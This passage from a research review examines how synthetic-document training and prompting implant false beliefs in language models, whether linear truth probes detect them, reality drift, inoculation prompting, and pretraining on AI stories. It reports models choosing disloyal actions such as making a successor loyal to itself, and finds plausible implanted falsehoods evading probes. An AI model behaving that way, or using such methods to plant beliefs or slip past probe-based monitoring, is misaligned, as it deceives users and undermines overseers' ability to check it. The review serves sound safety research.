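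Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on generality, although models were less likely to use the most absurd claims in practical tasks. A model can therefore reason several steps from a claim that is only in its prompt, so such reasoning is poor evidence that the model's own assessment of the claim has changed.

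### Challenging the claim

The two methods differed in robustness. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that asserted the false claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

One of the false claims was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment in 2022 removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when they had actually rejected it. When the claim was only in the prompt and the researchers told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, it correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on synthetic documents answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and gave supporting details.

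Most trained-in claims survived such challenges, but whether a claim survived depended on how plausible it was before training. Slocum's team sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The table's last column gives the results of a strict probe test described below.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | Trained-in claim under challenge | Claims the strict probe missed |
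|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly survived | All |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survived | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived | None |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | None |

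The model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Extra reasoning made little difference to trained-in claims. When Qwen3-32B thought at length before answering, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

Slocum's team also told an ordinary model to *pretend* that a claim was true. It answered simple questions much like the trained model, but stopped maintaining the claim when told to scrutinise its answers. It was also much less likely than the trained model to repeat subtle claims, or false claims about events before its cutoff, when a wrong answer would cause real harm. Nichols and Stich's student behaved similarly when she touched 9-1-1 on a real telephone without pressing the buttons.

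These results support the view that pretence doesn't change a model's assessment of what is true, but some kinds of context have a stronger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the facts, trained models often gave up their false claims. A search result that supported a false claim also strongly influenced the ordinary model, which otherwise had the facts right. Of the sources the researchers compared, search results had the most influence and system prompts had the least. Claims in a system prompt may therefore have little influence partly because the model treats that source as less reliable.

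### What the probes found

Slocum's team first used an ordinary truth probe, trained on general-knowledge questions. The probe usually scored a false claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim came from the prompt or from synthetic documents. The exception was the egregious claims, most of which it still scored as false.

The ordinary probe may partly detect what the model is currently going along with. If its scores are taken at face value, a prompt can change what a model represents as true almost as thoroughly as training can. But the model readily abandoned the prompted claims, and telling it to scrutinise its beliefs lowered the probe scores of those claims more than those of trained-in claims.

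The stricter test was whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The researchers trained 20 false and 20 true claims into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained it on. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

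This probe identified the subtle and egregious falsehoods but missed most of the plausible ones. Training a model on synthetic documents can therefore lead a linear probe to classify a false claim as true, at least when the claim is plausible.

To see what the strict probe relied on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. One feature that counted towards "false" responded to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to go round the moon. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims partly as suppositions, even though nobody presented them that way. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers picked the feature by hand from the probe's top 20. Other features responded to how normal or conventional something was, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually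 often, so the probe may have been detecting their style.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would believe any fact placed in a tag, without retraining for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each came after a tag containing a false fact, which weakened the separation the model normally keeps between its prompt and its own knowledge.

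The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about unseen facts, training on only 100 facts raised this rate from 0.09 to 0.65, compared with 0.86 after training on 10,000, which suggests that the model was mainly learning how to treat the tag. When a user objected twice, the original model stuck to the tagged fact in 0.6% of conversations and a trained model did so in 47%. Models trained on a single fact in the usual way stuck to their fact even more often.

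A model could learn to stop mentioning its prompt without changing its assessment of the fact, so Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside it with the Jacobian lens, which computes

word scores = U · norm(J·h)

Here h is the list of activations at a middle layer. J is a matrix that estimates how a small change in h would change the activations at the final layer. The function norm and the matrix U are the model's own last steps, which turn its final activations into a score for every token.

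The falsity count is the number of words such as "false" among the ten highest-scoring tokens. At the end of the tag, the original model's count averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model's count averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the model no longer seemed to represent the difference. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave much the same result, which makes it less likely that training had just made the old lens unreliable.

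The ordinary model could therefore use a false claim, name its source and still register it as false. This is a fairly good example of the quotation marks in Leslie's theory of pretence. But having the claim in context isn't enough to produce this separation, because the trained model had it in context too. The separation seems to depend on how training has taught the model to treat its context.

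Larger models may keep more of this separation. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B followed tagged facts about 90% of the time, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt never rose above 20%.

In a second stage, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without ever naming the tag, even in its written reasoning. Their belief rate measures almost exactly this behavior. A model's silence about its prompt is some evidence of belief if it wasn't trained to be silent. But once training rewards silence, a high belief rate may show only that the training worked, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge. The first stage has a milder version of this problem, because they had removed any mention of the tag from the documents used in that stage.

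The lens is better evidence because the model wasn't trained to lower its falsity count. After the second stage, the model was also more likely to abandon facts with higher counts when the user objected. Before that stage, the two were unrelated, so the lens can't reliably predict how firmly a model will hold a particular claim.

### Telling real things from invented ones

Implanting one false claim can also weaken a model's general ability to tell fact from fiction. To measure this, researchers ask whether a named thing is "real or fictional" and compare the probabilities the model gives the two answers:

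p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

Here e is the thing named. Reality separation is the average for real things minus the average for fictional ones:

reality separation = mean p(real things) − mean p(fictional things)

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models could tell real things, such as the Irrawaddy River, from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". A score of 1 means the model tells them apart perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't tell them apart at all. The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.938 (0.946 for real things minus 0.008 for invented ones). Models trained on documents about a single false fact averaged 0.620 (0.963 minus 0.343). They still recognised real things but were much more likely than the original to accept invented ones as real. The model trained to believe its tag scored 0.842.

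Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call the loss of this separation "reality drift". They trained models on synthetic documents describing an AI with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself or steering conversations towards animal welfare. The documents mentioned invented companies and products, which the models predictably came to treat as real. But the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real also rose, from 1% to 55%.

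Developers usually train on synthetic documents after a model has been through post-training. Nutter's team suspected that this disturbs what post-training has taught, so they tried a method they call grafting. They trained the base model, the version before post-training, on the documents, then added the resulting change to the finished model:

grafted weights = finished model's weights + change learned by the base model

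The table gives the average reality separation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and comparison | Original | Trained after post-training | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, real and made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, real things and known fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real and made-up things | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real things and known fiction | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |

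Grafting's weaker effect doesn't fully explain why it does less damage. On Llama, grafted models did show much less of the intended habit. But when the researchers implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B, they also compared the two methods at similar strengths of belief, and the grafted model kept a separation of 80.5, compared with 60.3 for the other model.

In a separate experiment, Nutter's team trained a base model on the documents first, then applied their own, smaller version of post-training. The resulting model rated made-up things as only 5 percentage points more likely to be real than a comparison model did. This supports the team's suspicion that most of the damage comes from training on the documents after post-training.

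Starting each document with a tag that the model reads but isn't trained to produce also helped. On Qwen3-14B, this cut the average probability the model gave to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it also weakened the intended habit. Nutter and colleagues note that stronger effects often came with more damage, so researchers who want a model to believe one false claim may have to accept some harm to its judgement of other claims.

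### Labelling falsehoods and training on pretence

If a model can tell that a training document is false or part of a role-play, it might learn the content without accepting it. Slocum and colleagues labelled every synthetic document as written to make language models believe a falsehood, and some labels also listed the false parts. Llama could identify the labelled documents as false when asked, but training on them still implanted the claims. The labels made a clear difference only for egregious claims. Marsh and Fazio's warnings to students that their stories contained errors were similarly ineffective.

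Telling the model to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompt set out the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer accepted the claims. Putting the same instruction above ordinary documents protected the model only partly, and labelling conversations as false without asking the model to pretend helped only with egregious claims.

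So training on false content doesn't always change a model's own assessment. Slocum's team suggest that the training affected a part of the model that plays roles but not its usual truthful character. They didn't test this mechanism, but the result is what we would expect if training had led the model to attribute the claims to a character other than the assistant.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence about behaviour in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

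The method also works on worse behaviour. Tan's team prefaced training examples with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow from narrow training. They think the preface makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

Lack of surprise can't be the whole explanation if it is meant to cover facts too. Slocum's most detailed labels summarised the false claims, which should have made the documents less surprising, but the model still came to accept most of the claims. It may matter whether the preface gets the model itself to produce the unwanted content. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that prefaces worked better when they elicited more of the bad behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports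 that many prefaces fail to elicit the behaviour, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests, and that asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" elicited more of it.

Adding a preface to training examples doesn't fully limit the behavior the model learns to prompts with that preface. Tan and colleagues found that prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misconduct, although none of the training examples had used them.

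### Stories about AI in training text

Some of the stories in a model's pre-training data are about AI, and developers don't put a preface before every story. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves as an assistant. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, adding synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations to some of the training data. These documents included science-fiction passages, film plots, research papers and news articles, and made up about 1% of the text.

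The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved ones cut it to 9%. Removing most text about AI from the ordinary data, including stories about characters such as HAL 9000, lowered the rate to 31%.

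The good examples also reduced bad choices on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, from 40% to 6%. The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained model that had been given them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The bad examples had no effect on the questions without matching documents, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

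Tice and colleagues didn't test fiction separately from factual writing, so we can't tell how much the stories contributed. The choices also show how a model predicts an AI assistant will act, which isn't the same as what it treats as true. A story about a disobedient computer may make the assistant slightly more disobedient without changing the model's factual answers.

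## Why studies of internal truth signals disagree

Studies disagree about whether text in a model's context changes its truth signal. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting Llama to play a historical character barely moved the signal. Slocum and colleagues found that a convincing prompt made most false claims register as true in the same model, and Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation could reverse the signal for claims about the conversation's subject. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different kinds of text and scored the outcomes differently.

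### How the designs differ

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| False claims | Beliefs of a character's era, such as the aether | 24 invented claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity | Wrong answers about the model's consciousness or about chakras |
| Plausibility | Once mainstream, now rejected | Four grades, from plausible to absurd | Disputed for consciousness, low for chakras |
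| Frame | A role, set by a system prompt or biographical facts | A system prompt arguing that the claim is true | A conversation in which the model seems to make such claims itself |
| Where the statement sits | User's turn | Model's turn | Model's turn |
| Token read | Last token of the statement | The letter of a multiple-choice answer | "Yes" or "No" |
| Layer read | 30 and 56 of 80 | 35 of 80 | Chosen by accuracy on general facts |
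| Probe training | 1,600 plain statements | 200 answers to multiple-choice questions | Yes/no questions on general facts, with and without opposite day |
| Type of result | Contrast with matched false claims | Absolute verdict of true or false | Contrast between right and wrong answers |

Sturgeon's and Slocum's results differ even though both teams used Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of model can't be the reason. The framing probably matters more. Darwin's system prompt describes a cautious Victorian naturalist and doesn't mention the aether, whereas Slocum's prompts stated the false claim and argued for it. The conversations about consciousness and chakras also stated their claims explicitly. A probe that partly measures agreement with the preceding text would therefore give higher scores in Slocum's study and in the study that used those conversations. But the story about life in the sun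 also stated its claims at length, and it hardly changed Gemma's signal. It may matter whether the text presents a claim as true, but nobody seems to have tested this by giving one model the same claims in each kind of frame.

The studies' different measures could also make similar changes look very different. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, falsehoods believed in the persona's era averaged 0.43 on Llama after persona fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, already well above an ordinary falsehood. If a prompt raised a false claim from 0.40 to 0.55 and lowered the corresponding truth from 0.60 to 0.45, Sturgeon's team would report a modest lift of 0.15. Slocum's team would report a complete inversion, because they counted how often the probe called the false answer true and the true answer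 false. An absurd claim that rose from 0 to 0.40 would not count on their measure.

The way Slocum's probe was trained may be another cause. A typical training question gave a sentence such as "Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a Colombian airline" and asked which of two categories it belonged to, so the model could find the right answer in the question itself. A probe trained on such questions might partly learn whether an answer fits the context, which would favour a claim that the system prompt had just argued for. Slocum and colleagues checked that the probe could sort simple true and false statements, so it can't be measuring only whether an answer fits the context.

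### Which differences researchers have tested

Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's own turn, as Slocum's team had done. This is some evidence that placement doesn't explain the conflict. However, the appendix they cite describes a different check, which tested whether retrained probes resemble the original, and gives no figures for the change of placement.

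Slocum's team found that their probe often scored the implanted claims as true in multiple-choice answers, but less often in ordinary chat replies. But in chat replies, it also scored many of the false claims as true on the unmodified model, which had never seen the prompts or the training documents. The probe may work less well on chat replies, so we can't tell which format gives the better reading.

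The choice of layer affects the size of Sturgeon's result more than its direction. With 32 biographical facts in the context, the protection gap between era-believed and era-false claims rose from 0.29 at layer 18 to 1.11 at layer 32. Raw scores at different layers aren't strictly comparable, and the probe did worst at layer 32 on kinds of statement it hadn't been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.70. Layer 56 is a safer choice, because the probe scored 0.92 there on ordinary statements in chat format. Lampinen's reversals appeared across most of the layers where the probe worked at all, so an unlucky choice of layer probably didn't cause them.

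### How layer, difficulty and instructions affect a probe

Poulis and colleagues deliberately varied such choices on four small models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared a direction that tracks truth in all sentences with one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. A researcher who studied only layer 12 would conclude that truth has two equally important directions, even though that layer is an intermediate stage in the model's computation of truth.

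Probe scores also depended on how difficult the claims were. A probe trained on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored almost perfectly on similar claims but only 0.57, barely better than guessing, on lists of five cities. A new probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model did represent some of the answer, but in a way the first probe couldn't detect. In studies that test the remote consequences of a claim, a low score may therefore only mean that the question took several steps.

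The experiment most relevant to this disagreement varied the instructions around a statement. Poulis's team presented "The city of Paris is in France" either alone or between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two versions gave truth directions almost at right angles. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer", the direction closely matched the one for the statement alone. The cue to answer therefore seems to matter more than the request to judge. Replacing the question with a meaningless phrase, while keeping "Answer:", also changed the direction, but by less.

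Sturgeon's team read activations on statements the model hadn't been asked to judge, whereas the other two teams read them on answers to questions. Poulis's results suggest that these two cases could involve different directions even without a story or role. The comparison is inexact because Poulis's team read the activations just before an answer, while the other teams read them on the answer itself.

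*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained probes on plain statements about six topics, then tested them on the same facts with a "not" added. The probes failed on every topic with Llama 2 7B, worked on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six with the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. On the more capable models, four kinds of probe gave similar results, which suggests that the earlier failures came more from the models than from the probes. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or", and on question answering.

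*Probing the Geometry of Truth* counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, and that is a low bar. It also probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where Poulis's team found the reversing direction still strong, so a deeper layer might have worked better. The two studies are otherwise fairly compatible. Truth directions carry over well between simple facts, especially in larger models, but badly to claims that require counting or several steps of arithmetic. The three conflicting studies use mostly simple claims and large models, so the failure with "not" is unlikely to explain why they disagree.

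### How a rotated direction can look like a changed assessment

A probe measures along one fixed line. Imagine a radar that reports only how far north one ship is of another. Ship T, which stands for true answers, starts 10 km due north of ship F, which stands for false ones, and the radar shows 10. If T moves round until it is 10 km due east of F, the radar shows 0, although the ships are as far apart as before. If T keeps going, the reading becomes negative. In general,

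reading = d × cos θ

where d is the distance between the ships and θ is the angle that T has moved round. At 60° the reading is 5, and at 120° it is −5. In the same way, a story could change the direction in which a model separates true from false without changing which claims it puts on which side. A probe trained before the story would then give a weak or reversed score.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured such angles in four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. They had each model support and refute the same statement, with and without a relevant text in the context, and compared the activations just before the true and the false response. The truth directions with and without the text were almost at right angles in the early layers and most alike in the middle layers, though they never matched completely. Texts that contradicted what the model had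 learned rotated the direction more than texts that agreed with it. The context also usually increased the distance between true and false, whereas we would expect that distance to shrink if the context had merely confused the model.

However, for any one statement, the true and false responses also differ in whether they support or refute it. Part of the rotation may therefore come from how the model represents its instructions.

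When Sturgeon's team changed a model's weights, they refitted the truth probe in case the truth direction had rotated. At layer 56, the new direction was about 35° from the original after persona fine-tuning and about 66° after character training. They also tested the model with emergent misalignment using the original probe and scale. The lift for claims denying historical atrocities was then 0.48 rather than 0.29, so rotation hadn't created it. For system prompts and biographical facts, they used only the original probe because these don't change the weights. But Adarsh's results suggest that context can rotate the direction without training, so a fixed probe could have missed part of what those prompts did.

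Training a new probe inside the frame can also mislead. Suppose the chakras conversation had changed Gemma's assessment. The right and wrong answers about chakras would still be far apart, so a probe trained on them with the correct labels would learn the reversed direction. Its accuracy would then wrongly suggest that Gemma still represented the right answers as true. Researchers can avoid this by training the new probe on unrelated facts inside the same conversation and testing it on chakras. If it ranks the answers about chakras correctly, the direction has rotated. If it gets other facts right and chakras wrong, something has changed in how Gemma represents chakras in particular.

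Lampinen's results come close to this test because the original probe worked on general facts, which rules out a reversal of the whole truth direction. The direction could still have rotated for one subject only, and Adarsh's finding about contradictory texts makes this more plausible.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use the same claims and models throughout. Researchers could test both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B on false claims ranging from absurd ones to slightly wrong ones, such as that the sun is 1.2 million kilometres across (it is about 1.4 million). They should first check that the model knows the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by asking the ordinary assistant each question five times and dropping the questions it got wrong.

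Each claim would then appear, word for word, in four texts of equal length: a story, a role-play, a supposition and an assertion by a user with no special expertise. Matching texts about another subject would serve as controls. The researchers would measure the truth signal before any frame, then during and after each one. Each time, they would place the test statement once in the user's turn and once in the model's, giving two readings before any frame and 16 during or after the frames. A user's assertion has no frame to close, so its "after" readings would follow a change of subject.

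At every point, the researchers would also ask the model directly whether the claim is true, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect later readings. They would score each statement with the original probe and with a second probe trained on unrelated facts inside the same frame.

All three views predict that the claim will read as false before the frame. The table gives the predicted shift towards "true", first during the frame and then after it. The predictions for the view that a model has no assessment outside a role are based on the assumption that the signal follows whoever is speaking.

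| Frame | Statement in | Role-play leaves the assessment in place | A conversation can change it | No assessment outside a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | User's turn | None, none | Small, smaller | None, none |
| Story | Model's turn | None, none | Small, smaller | Large, none |
| Role | User's turn | None, none | Large, some | None, none |
| Role | Model's turn | None, none | Large, some | Large, none |
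| Supposition | User's turn | None, none | Small, smaller | None, none |
| Supposition | Model's turn | None, none | Small, smaller | None, none |
| User assertion | User's turn | None, none | Some, some | Large, large |
| User assertion | Model's turn | None, none | Some, some | None, none |

The role-play rows are the most informative. If the signal doesn't change in either placement while the character asserts the claim, role-play hasn't changed the model's assessment. A shift in both placements would mean the conversation had changed how the model represents the claim itself. If the signal shifts only in the model's turn, it is probably tracking the character who is speaking. Lampinen's test of the sun story doesn't fill the "during" cell for stories, because the question came after the story and the assistant answered it.

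The model's answers after the pretend frame ends would be a separate check. If role-play leaves the model's assessment of what is true in place, both the signal and the answers should be normal. If a conversation can change that assessment, the answers should stay shifted wherever the signal does. If everything depends on the role, any answer that still follows the pretended claim should come with a signal that also fits the character.
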